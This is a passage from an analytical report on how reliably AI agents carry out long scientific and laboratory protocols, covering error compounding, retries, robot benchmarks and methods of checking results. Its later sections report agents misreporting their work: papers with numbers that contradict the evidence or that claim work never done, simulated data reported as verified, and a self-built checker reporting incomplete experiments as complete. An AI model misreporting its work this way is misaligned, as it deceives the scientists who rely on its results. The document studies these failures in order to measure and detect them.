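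METR (2026) agrees that nobody can fit horizons at 99 percent or above without much larger and better benchmarks. Horizons at lower success rates are also uncertain, often by a factor of two in both directions from the choice of tasks alone, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Another re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Any 99 percent horizon today is an extrapolation, so a laboratory that needs 99 percent reliability will have to measure it on its own protocol.

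### When one error leads to another

All of these curves summarise finished tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how reliability changes from step to step, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

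All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs when answering without written reasoning. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they had trouble keeping a running total while doing both. Their accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on.

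To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a clean record, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone hurt their accuracy. The largest models handled length almost perfectly, but they too made more errors as the share of errors in the record rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

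Reasoning in writing before answering removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to do this were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. GPT-5, which also reasons first, could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. That is about one error in 9,800 additions, well below the one in 4,000 that the 40-step protocol needs for 99 percent. Additions are much easier than laboratory steps, but error rates this low are possible for some kinds of work.

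Self-conditioning starts only after an agent's first error, so it does not lower the share of perfect runs. But it may make the agent less likely to recover from that error, and if the agent carries the record of that run into the next protocol, it may start that one at a disadvantage. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures looked like self-conditioning, though they admit that it is hard to tell which steps are correct in such tasks.

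In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured the decline on work closer to what agents do in offices. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 programming, web research and document processing tasks, in 23,392 runs. With the simpler of their two software setups, average success fell from 76 percent on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52 percent on those that take a person two hours or more.

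In Khanal and colleagues' results, eight of ten models did better than $r^n$ predicts on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, although the paper concludes that reliability falls faster than $r^n$. The prediction assumes that these tasks have about four times as many steps as short ones, so a model's success rate on them should be the fourth power of its rate on short tasks. Qwen3 30B, one of the paper's two examples, did much worse, with a success rate of 22 percent against a predicted 33. The other example, Mistral Nemo, fell short of the prediction on medium tasks but not on long ones.

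Their explanation is that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so errors cluster. But clustering alone would make success decline more slowly than $r^n$, as in the clinics example. A steeper decline requires steps to be less reliable in longer tasks, and there is some sign of this in the data. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1 percent of its short runs and 25 percent of its longest. Errors have had little time to accumulate by then, so the longest tasks were probably harder from the start.

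The kind of work mattered more than its length. In programming, the share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 90 percent on the shortest tasks to 44 percent on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 74 to 71 percent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, while programming tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. The number of actions that depend on one another is therefore a better guide to how errors compound than the time a person would take.

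### Repairing errors along the way

So far we have assumed that a single error fails the run. Suppose a share $c$ of errors are caught and repaired, by the agent or through a check, before they do damage. The effective error rate per step then drops from $1-r$ to $(1-r)(1-c)$. For the agent that completes half its 40-step runs, repairing 90 percent of errors would raise the success rate to 93 percent. Reaching 99 percent would require repairing 98.5 percent of errors.

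Asking a model to check its own work may not be enough to stop errors from compounding. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at each turn, some improved at first but then ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing because they also made mistakes when verifying. Showing models only the most recent turns worked better because they saw fewer of their old errors.

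Splitting a long task into short ones helps when something tests each piece and the agent can redo the bad ones, but splitting alone does not. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting and estimate that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80 percent on their longest tasks to the 93 percent it achieves on short ones. But 93 percent is the chance of completing one piece. Four pieces in a row would all succeed about 75 percent of the time, which is worse than leaving the task whole.

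*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$ moves, a little over a million. Even an error rate of one in a thousand per move, which is good by most standards, would make an error-free solution essentially impossible.

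Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to a model for every move. Each call receives only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and has to return one move and the new position. Several calls answer the same question, and MAKER goes on asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong ones agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

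$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move. MAKER also discards answers that are unusually long or badly formatted, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

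In theory, if each step of the 40-step protocol succeeds 98.3 percent of the time, requiring a lead of two votes would raise the overall success rate from 50 to 98.8 percent, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.98 percent.

However, the puzzle has several features that most laboratory work lacks. One strategy covers every move, and a few numbers describe the entire position, so a new call to the model doesn't need the history of earlier moves. Each question has a single right answer in a fixed format, so a program can compare votes by exact match. The errors were mostly unrelated: in two trials on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both. Even so, one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

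Voting fails when the model leans towards a wrong answer. If it picks a suitable reference gene 40 percent of the time and the same unsuitable one otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a suitable choice to 23 percent. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which means following a given strategy, from insight, which means finding one. Their million-move run tested only execution. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had models vote on how to split up the task, with results they call promising. They leave open how many important problems can be split into small enough steps.

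Physical steps are also difficult because voting can determine which command to send to a robot, but not how much liquid ended up in the well.

### Steps that use up the sample

In the puzzle, no disk moves until the vote is over, and a bad answer costs only another call to the model. A protocol has steps like that and steps that destroy what they work on. In the qPCR example:

| Step | Does voting suit it? | Can the agent redo it? |
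|---|---|---|
| Calculate dilution volumes | Yes, there is one right number | Yes, until the robot pipettes |
| Assign samples to wells | Yes, a program can compare the layouts | Yes, until the robot fills the plate |
| Break open the cells | Only for choosing the command | No, the cells are gone |
| Convert RNA to cDNA | Only for choosing the command | Only if some RNA is left |
| Choose the reference gene | Poorly, the votes may share a bias | Only if the plate includes another candidate gene |
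| Calculate the fold change | Yes, once the method is fixed | Yes, from the saved readings |

Retrying failed steps greatly improves reliability where it is possible. If a step is 98.3 percent reliable and a perfect check allows one retry, the chance of failing both times is about 0.03 percent. Suppose that 12 of the 40 steps use up something irreplaceable and that the agent can retry any of the other 28 once. The protocol then succeeds 81 percent of the time, up from 50 percent without retries. Nearly all the remaining failures come from the 12 steps that can't be repeated, so more retries of the other steps would hardly help. To get all 12 right in 99 percent of runs, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 1,200 on each.

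For a similar problem in databases, Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, recommends letting agents explore freely and putting the checks at commit points, where an effect becomes irreversible or a result goes out for others to use. In the qPCR protocol, the robot's program should be tested before the robot breaks open the cells, and the purity of the RNA should be checked before the reverse transcriptase is added. A laboratory can also make a one-chance step repeatable by holding back part of the sample, if there is enough.

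Retrying can also cause errors. Zhang warns that repeating an operation that had already succeeded duplicates its effect. A robot might dispense 5 microlitres into a well and then lose its connection before confirming. If the agent sends the command again, the well ends up with 10. Before repeating a physical step, the agent has to find out what is in the well, because a log of the commands it sent doesn't show whether the robot carried them out.

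## How often agents complete scientific procedures

In 2026, several groups tested agents on scientific work. Their headline scores range from 11 to 97 percent, and both the tasks and the definitions of success vary widely.

### Reproducing a published study

The longest of these tests covers work done entirely on a computer. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) turned 20 published computational biology papers into tasks. For each task, the agent received the paper's raw data, a research objective, a list of required analyses and a general plan of the methods, and had to write and run all the code itself. The raw data averaged 67 gigabytes per task, and each task required between 4 and 14 outputs, such as a table of genes whose activity differs between two conditions. A program compared every output with the published one. An agent's score is the share of outputs that it reproduced faithfully enough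 to preserve the paper's scientific interpretation.

Koch ran 13 models on the 20 tasks. The average run took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the largest took 24 hours and cost $525. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48, followed closely by Kimi K3 at 0.47 and by GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, both at 0.46. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored zero. These scores were published in August, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they are not the limit of what agents can do now.

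Koch concludes that agents are getting close to being able to do the computational work of a whole study, but still struggle to carry out a specified plan reliably from raw data to final outputs. GPT 5.6 Sol's top score of 48 percent doesn't show how many studies it completed. It could have reproduced every output in nine of the 20 studies, or about half the outputs in each without completing any.

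Some outputs come straight from the raw data, while others need two, three or more stages of analysis. Averaged over all the models, agents reproduced 30 percent of the first-stage outputs and 24 percent of those that needed at least three stages. That is a small drop. If a later output can only be right when the earlier ones are, an agent that got the first stage right went on to get the third right about 80 percent of the time, or 89 percent per extra stage. Most of the failures therefore happened at the start, in processing the raw data. (The estimate is rough, because a list of affected biological pathways can match the published one even if the table behind it is slightly off.)

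A language model also reviewed each run and tagged what went wrong. Weak runs often ended early or got stuck repeating an action that had already failed. Among the best quarter of runs, only one ended early and none got stuck, so any errors in these runs were nearly always in finished files.

Average scores are a poor guide to how an agent will do on a particular protocol. GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.5 differed by only 0.02 overall, but on one study of gene regulation in fruit flies, GLM 5.2 scored 0.5 and GPT 5.5 scored 0.25.

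### Reaching the right conclusion

BixBench3 specifies which analyses the agent should do. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* introduces scBench-Long, which lets the agent choose its methods and grades only its conclusion. The agent receives a scientific question and raw or nearly raw measurements from individual cells, and must answer in a fixed vocabulary so that a program can mark it right or wrong.

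LatchBio, a biology software company, tested 17 combinations of model and harness on 21 questions, in 1,068 runs. A harness is the software that gives the model tools, determines how long it works and handles its errors. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs, or 25.4 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 14 and GPT-5.5 passed 10.

Other models then scored each run on its intermediate steps. Runs with the right conclusion received 75.9 percent of the available credit on average, and runs with the wrong conclusion received 58.7 percent. At those rates, a system that reached the right conclusion in a quarter of its runs would average 63 percent for its steps.

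The agents often got correct intermediate results but combined them incorrectly. In questions about melanoma, they tended to identify the immune cells attacking the tumour by familiar marker genes, although the evidence they needed was in the data on which cells were in contact with the tumour and which had multiplied. These failures seem to come more from one hard step at the end than from an accumulation of small errors. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, however, LatchBio attributes the results on a companion benchmark of tissue data to accumulated errors. The best systems on that benchmark, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, passed 8 of 72 runs, or 11.1 percent.

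Agents did better at early drug discovery, where much of the work is looking up molecules, calculating their properties and searching patents and genetic databases. *Can AI Agents Do the Work of Drug Discovery?* (Siegel, 2026) reports that the best agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved about half of the 82 problems in DrugDiscoveryBench. They did well on questions with a few clear steps but tended to fail when an answer depended on seven or eight steps in a row, often because they dropped a condition from the original question partway through.

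Without any change to the model, some agents gained as much as 17 points from a different harness, and agents given an expert's plan got perfect or nearly perfect scores on tasks where they had scored zero. The plan named the steps, their order and the tools to use, but the agents still had to run every query and calculate every number themselves.

The agents in BixBench3 also had a plan, but it was general, and their raw data was enormous. A good laboratory protocol is closer to the expert's plan because it spells out each step, which is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to delegate a protocol to an agent. But the success rate depends on both the model and its harness, so a laboratory that changes either has to measure it again. The differences between harnesses were smaller in scBench-Long, where Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16 runs in Claude Code and 13 in another harness, a gap that could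 easily be chance.

### Writing a protocol for a robot

In May 2026, Angelopoulos and colleagues described an agent they had built into laboratory-control software. It wrote protocols correctly in 97 percent of 65 trials, all in simulated laboratories. The researchers gave it four different requests to mix colours and counted a trial as a success if the first version of the protocol needed no correction. The protocols had between 4 and 14 tasks. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced.

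The agent's errors most often came from assuming something it should have asked about. In one protocol, it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. When asked to optimise a 15-task crystallization procedure, it aimed only for a high yield, although the original procedure also aimed for purity and removal of impurities. It also let the shaking speed vary when it should have been constant. Protocols like these pass automatic validation because every device exists and every setting is within range.

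The agent can ask the scientist up to ten questions. When the researchers tried the crystallization request with this feature, the agent noticed that nobody had specified the goals and asked for them before writing anything. A laboratory can answer such questions before it leaves the agent to run the protocol alone, but nobody will be there to answer them during the run.

Protocols for a real laboratory are much harder to get right. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 stress test by Guo and colleagues in which agents sent 607 protocols to the workstations of a robotic chemistry laboratory. Experts judged 24.9 percent of the protocols executable.

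Tests of what a model knows about laboratory work are another step removed from doing the work. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes questions in which a biologist has planted an error in a protocol and the model has to find it. Its questions are more realistic than those in an earlier version of the benchmark, for example because they no longer offer multiple-choice answers, and accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that compared knowledge with practice directly and found that good answers to questions about the field did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory.

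### Completion rate and success rate

In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

Some studies of robots at the bench report a completion rate, which gives credit for each step:

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{steps completed, over all runs}}{\text{number of runs} \times \text{steps per run}}$$

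This is always at least as high as the success rate, which counts only runs in which every step worked.

*BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. The system uses robot arms that cost about $800. A language model splits a written protocol into steps, a vision model checks camera images before and after each step, and a third model moves the arms. The researchers tested each step alone, then ran workflows of two or three steps 20 times each. They report only completion rates for the workflows. The third column below gives the product of the single-step rates, and the last gives the success rates consistent with the reported completion rates.

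| Workflow | Each step alone | Multiplied | Completion rate | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a tube into the centrifuge | 57%, 48%, 100% | 27% | 57% | 0–55% |
| Unload the tube | 57%, 53%, 100% | 30% | 55% | 0–55% |
| Load a float into the water bath | 78%, 47%, 75% | 27% | 57% | 0–55% |
| Unload the float | 78%, 50%, 75% | 29% | 58% | 0–55% |
| Put two tubes in their racks | 53%, 65% | 35% | 73% | 45–70% |
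| Throw away two tubes | 90%, 55% | 50% | 75% | 50–75% |

In the first row, the robot completed 34 of 60 steps over 20 three-step runs. It could have completed 11 runs and one step of another, or fallen one or two steps short in every run.

A robot can complete most steps of a protocol and still fail the protocol as a whole. If it opens the centrifuge, drops the tube on the bench and closes the lid, it has completed two of three steps and scores 67 percent, but the tube is not in the centrifuge. The step completion rate helps an engineer see which steps to improve, but a laboratory that needs the tube in the centrifuge can't use a partly completed run.

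BixBench3 scores have a milder form of the same weakness. A correct table of gene activity can be useful even if a later analysis fails, provided someone knows which outputs to trust.

### From single steps to a whole protocol

The best data on how scores on individual steps relate to whole runs comes from *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its system controls a two-armed robot that works with ordinary pipettes, tubes and six-well plates. People first reviewed each protocol's requirements and taught the robot missing skills by demonstration, which took six hours for the first protocol and about two for the second. The robot then worked alone.

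The team tested 25 skills separately, 50 times each. The robot succeeded every time at 17 of them, and its average success rate across all 25 was 96.9 percent. The team then ran a 20-step protocol, in which the robot adds liquid to a plate and puts the plate in an incubator, and a 31-step protocol, in which it takes a plate out and washes it. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed every step in order, kept to the protocol's constraints throughout and passed a final inspection. The team did one set of 50 runs and another of 40, both with and without a recovery system that lets the robot retry a failed step, either directly or after putting things back in position.

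| | 20 steps | 31 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the average step, 0.969ⁿ | 53% | 37% |
| Measured without recovery, 50 runs | 54% | 40% |
| Measured without recovery, 40 runs | 50% | 35% |
| Measured with recovery, 50 runs | 66% | 58% |
| Measured with recovery, 40 runs | 65% | 53% |

Simple compounding predicts the results without recovery almost exactly. With only 50 runs, the measured success rate is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so the closeness of the match may be partly chance. The average also doesn't account for which skills each protocol uses. Five skills, including attaching a pipette tip and tightening a cap, caused 33 of the 39 failures in the single-skill tests. Multiplying the 25 measured rates gives 43 percent for a protocol that uses each skill once, which is still close to the results.

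However, the robot's failure rate rose during the run instead of staying constant. In the 40 runs of the shorter protocol without recovery, the robot failed at about 1 percent of the first five steps, 3 percent of the next ten and 6 percent of the last five, counting the final inspection. In the longer protocol, the rate rose from under 2 percent to 5 percent. In METR's data the hazard falls as tasks go on, but those data average over many different tasks, whereas this robot repeated the same one. The later steps may be harder, or small misalignments and missing drops of liquid from earlier steps may accumulate. In either case, a late failure wastes the sample and reagents the robot has already used.

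Testing skills one at a time would also miss some kinds of failure. Of the 33 runs that still failed with recovery switched on, Zhang and colleagues attributed eight mainly to timing or the transition between steps. Of 51 runs in which the robot completed every step, four failed the final inspection.

Judging by the 50-run results, the agent corrected about a third of the errors in the shorter protocol and two fifths in the longer one. To reach a 90 percent success rate on the shorter protocol, it would have to correct about 83 percent of them.

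The same researchers adapted three rival systems to their robot, including BioProVLA-Agent. The rivals averaged 41 to 54 percent success on the single skills, and none completed the 20-step protocol, because the chance of failure compounds with each step. At 54 percent per step, a 20-step run would succeed about five times in a million.

At a success rate of 96.9 percent per step, a robot would complete a 40-step procedure 28 percent of the time. A robot of this kind would need far more than 40 steps for the qPCR measurement, because picking up the pipette, attaching a tip and drawing up liquid each count as a separate step.

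The newest model in any of these studies is Claude Opus 5.5, which Xu and colleagues used in November 2026 to control a robot arm. They set several criteria for each run, such as the right mass of water in each dish and no spills. The agent saved its programs and measurements for use in later runs. In the 14 runs with this memory, it met 40 of 43 criteria (93 percent), but it met every criterion in only 11 runs (79 percent).

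All three missed criteria came from the first three attempts at splitting water between two dishes. The agent noticed that about 0.8 grams of water still arrived after it stopped pouring, so it saved a rule to stop earlier. Both later attempts succeeded. An average over all 14 runs therefore understates how well the agent pours now. When the researchers made it split the water without any saved programs, it met one of three criteria.

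The agent met all eight criteria for the four-hour gel preparation, but it did the procedure only once, and an agent with a 50% success rate would have an even chance of the same result. Meeting the criteria is also weak evidence that the final measurement was right. They required a conductivity reading for each of the two gels, and the readings were 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, although both gels came from the same mixture. A gel that the researchers made by hand also measured 0.71. All three values fall within the published range for similar gels, but that range is wide, from 0.01 to 2.2.

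### Google's wet-lab prototype

On October 16, Google Research (2026) presented a prototype for an autonomous wet laboratory, which handles liquids and biological samples, in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. An agent designs molecules, arranges the experiments on a pipetting robot, reads the results and plans the next round. Zhang (2026) describes how the prototype works in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, an article from the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The article covers a demonstration and includes no success rate to compare with those from the robot studies.

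The control software, VERID, keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the workbench, including the robot arm's position, the type and amount of liquid in each well and the number of pipette tips left. Before a command goes to the robot, VERID checks it against this copy for collisions, attempts to draw liquid from an empty well and containers of the wrong type. It also saves video and a log of every action so that researchers can trace problems afterwards. Before the agent can change the plan in response to a result, VERID must recheck the state of the equipment and samples.

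Such checks would catch many of the mistakes that occurred with BioAgent's robot and the Opentrons protocols, and would do so before the robot used up any sample. But they depend on the digital copy being accurate. If a tip picks up less liquid than specified and no sensor detects the shortfall, the copy will be wrong from then on.

Google calls the system a research prototype and does not let it run experiments alone. Researchers review the molecular sequences the agent proposes, check the experimental plan and supervise the robot while it runs.

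One experiment in the demonstration involved myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. The agent judged that it had found a better molecule, but a control showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. Checks for collisions and empty wells can't catch this kind of mistake. After the agent changed its design rules, the next round went better.

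## Failures that look like successes

Without the control in Google's myoglobin experiment, the agent would have reported an improved molecule that did not recognise its target. That would have been a silent failure, meaning a failed run that produces a normal-looking result and raises no alarm. The over-diluted standards in the qPCR example would cause another, because the efficiency would look normal but the agent would report a 6.9-fold change instead of an eightfold one.

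A crash wastes time and reagents, but nobody mistakes it for a result. Nobody mistakes a refusal for a result either, such as when the agent declines to start or continue because the RNA is too impure. A true null result is a success, because the agent did every step correctly and found no change where there was none. But a silent failure can look like a true null result. For example, if the agent reuses a pipette tip and mixes treated and untreated samples, a real effect may shrink until it disappears.

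A crash can also become a silent failure when the surrounding software hides it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the records of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and writes code to answer questions, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the script running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

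### The accepted-error rate

Suppose a share $p$ of runs succeed, and a check accepts all of them. It also wrongly accepts a share $s$ of the failed runs, which is its miss rate. Good accepted results then make up a share $p$ of all runs, and bad accepted results a share $(1-p)s$. The share of accepted results that are wrong, the accepted-error rate, is

$$\frac{(1-p)s}{p + (1-p)s}$$

| Success rate | Miss rate | Runs accepted | Accepted results that are wrong |
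|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 2% | 51% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 50% | 97.5% | 2.6% |

An agent that fails half the time but has a very good check gives slightly more trustworthy results than an agent that fails one time in 20 but has a poor check. The first agent needs nearly twice as many runs for each accepted result.

The ratio of wrong to correct results among those accepted is $s(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate and $s$ is the share of failures the check misses. Halving the miss rate therefore helps as much as halving the ratio of failures to successes, which for an agent at 50 percent would mean raising its success rate to 67 percent. To keep wrong results to 1 percent of those accepted, a check can miss only about 1 percent of failures if the agent succeeds half the time, but 9 percent if it succeeds 90 percent of the time and 19 percent if it succeeds 95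 percent of the time.

Discarding crashed runs is also a check, but a weak one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Beel and colleagues of the AI Scientist, an early system for automated research. Five of its 12 experiments failed to execute, and four of the seven manuscripts from the rest contained incorrect or invented numbers. At most three of the 12 experiments succeeded. Someone who discarded only the crashed runs would have missed four of the nine failures and accepted seven manuscripts, 57 percent of them wrong.

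Real checks also reject some good results. If a check rejects a share $f$ of them, the first term in the denominator shrinks and the accepted-error rate rises:

$$\frac{(1-p)s}{p(1-f) + (1-p)s}$$

A check that rejects every result has a miss rate of zero, so a low miss rate means little unless you also know what share of good results the check accepts.

### Catching failures at the bench

The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of failure the check has to find. Setty and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory designed AEGIS to catch two kinds that a pipetting robot does not log. In the first, the program runs without an error message but spoils the assay. In the second, the program is correct, but the robot loses a tip or leaves liquid behind.

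A language model reads the robot's code and 22 written rules before the run to catch bad programs. One rule requires a fresh tip between any DNA sample and the no-template control. The team planted one error in each of 13 programs, and each of the five models tested caught all 13. Pattern matching without a language model missed five of 15 errors, which were the 13 planted ones and two tip-reuse bugs already in the Opentrons examples. Finding most of the missed errors required following the code's logic, as with a loop that reuses a tip by default.

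The models caught all 13 errors even without the rules, but three of the five also flagged eight of the nine correct programs. With the rules, no model flagged more than three correct programs. The rules therefore made the check usable by reducing false alarms.

A check that misses up to about 20 percent of such errors could still catch 13 out of 13. Every planted error also broke one of the 22 rules, so the test does not show how well AEGIS would catch mistakes that no rule covers. An unstable reference gene, for instance, would not show up in the pipetting code.

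The physical faults are harder to catch. A webcam films the pipette tip, and a statistical model trained on normal pipetting picks out wells that look unusual. A second model, which can interpret images, then looks at those wells and decides whether to pause the robot. The team planted faults in live runs, five times for each condition, and tried two settings:

| Planted fault | Image model sees only unusual wells | Image model sees every well |
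|---|---|---|
| No tip on the pipette | 5 of 5 caught | not tested |
| Red dye only partly dispensed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Yellow dye only partly dispensed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| No red dye drawn up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Water only partly dispensed | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Clear liquid in a clear tip is nearly invisible from the side. This is a serious problem for qPCR, where the samples and most reagents are colourless and the volumes are small. In recorded tests, the statistical model caught 64 percent of faults with a large pipette but only 31 percent with a small one. A sharper camera would help somewhat, but Setty and colleagues think the reliable solution is to photograph the plate from above after the run.

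Even the 64 percent is less useful than it sounds, because the model also flagged six of the ten normal wells in that test, though ten wells are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Suppose half the wells on a plate were faulty and the laboratory discarded every well the model flagged. By the formula above, 47 percent of the remaining wells would still be faulty, compared with 50 percent without a check. In AEGIS, the statistical model therefore can never pause the robot by itself. In the live runs, the image model wrongly paused the robot only once, on a normal well of water.

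### Checking what an agent reports

Even when an agent does the work well, its report may not describe that work correctly. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. All the work could be done in code. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each paper with the agent's code and logs, using a list of integrity conditions that the scientists had reviewed.

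Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents did not pass on any.

One broken condition was enough to fail a paper, and some breaches were minor, so the 84 percent of papers that failed did not necessarily reach false conclusions. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines the judge's reasons and describes, for example, a paper that claimed ten repeats of an experiment when the agent had run nine. The condition against typing made-up values into the code was broken only 1 percent of the time.

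The result also depends on which model judges the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. But both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so any bias GPT-6 Astra has toward its own maker's models probably does not explain those agents' lead.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers in 18 of the papers back to the agents' files by hand. They found 53 results without proper support, 47 of which were real values from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation reported as an error rate. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was a timer reading in seconds. The equivalent in qPCR would be reporting the fold change of the wrong gene.

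Mistakes like this defeat the most obvious automatic check, which is to search the files for the reported number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to that value in the files. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human annotators had seen and asked it to judge each number. On 129 numbers that had played no part in tuning the methods, the results were:

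| Check | Unsupported numbers accepted | Supported numbers rejected | Accepted numbers that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears somewhere in the files | 33 of 35 | 0 of 94 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 35 | 3 of 94 | 11% |
| Label-matching program | 6 of 35 | 43 of 94 | 11% |
| Both the model and the program accept it | 1 of 35 | 43 of 94 | 2% |

The program missed about half as many bad numbers as Claude did, but it rejected so many good ones that the two had the same accepted-error rate. Requiring both to accept a number worked much better. Claude missed 31 percent of the unsupported numbers and the program missed 17 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would miss about 5 percent of the same numbers, or two of the 35, and they both missed one. The counts are small, and the sample deliberately included many numbers that the program could confirm, so the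 percentages would differ for a whole paper. A supported number can also come from a badly run experiment. The program would confirm a 6.9-fold change that matched the saved analysis, even though the dilutions were wrong.

All of these checks require the agent's files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a test in which auditors had to spot hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written papers. They were right 53.7 percent of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5 percent with the files from the work. The test set was balanced, so guessing would have been right about half the time. A biologist who gets only a fold change and a well-written summary is in much the same position as an auditor with only the manuscript.

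### Warning signs that agents ignore

The record of a failed run often contains evidence of what went wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents from two public collections of mostly web research and programming tasks. Claude, an AI model, read each run from start to finish and recorded where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it and what the agents did next.

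In 72 of the 95 runs, the agents ended with a wrong output, and in the other 23 they gave no answer. Errors entered at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In a 40-step protocol, that would be around step 7, while the RNA is still on the filter.

In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on this evidence. The agents usually didn't mention it, but in 19 runs they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

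An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error, and they soon ran into the same problem again.

Wang and colleagues did not have people annotate any runs to compare with Claude's work. One collection already had human labels for the step that decided each failure, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label in 59 percent of runs. Claude often chose an earlier step, partly because it and the human labelers were looking for slightly different things. Hindsight is a larger weakness, because contradictory evidence is easier to spot in a run that is known to have failed. Successful runs, which the study left out, probably contain puzzling observations too, so a model that read the logs for contradictions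 might raise many false alarms. Even if it raised none and caught every failure that left evidence, it would miss the other 28 percent of failures. For an agent that succeeds half the time, 22 percent of accepted results would then be wrong.

### Why an agent is a weak check on itself

The easiest check is to ask the agent whether its work is finished and correct. Whenever an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it and asked it to review its work, repeating this up to five times or until the agent judged its paper complete. Only one of the 135 papers was complete by the judge model's standard. The researchers then read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work.

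One of these cases shows how the same false belief can affect both an agent's work and its check of that work. Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its list of experiments left out all four at one setting. It then used the same list to write a program that checked whether everything had run. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept trusting the program in later reviews. A check based on the original plan would have found the missing experiments.

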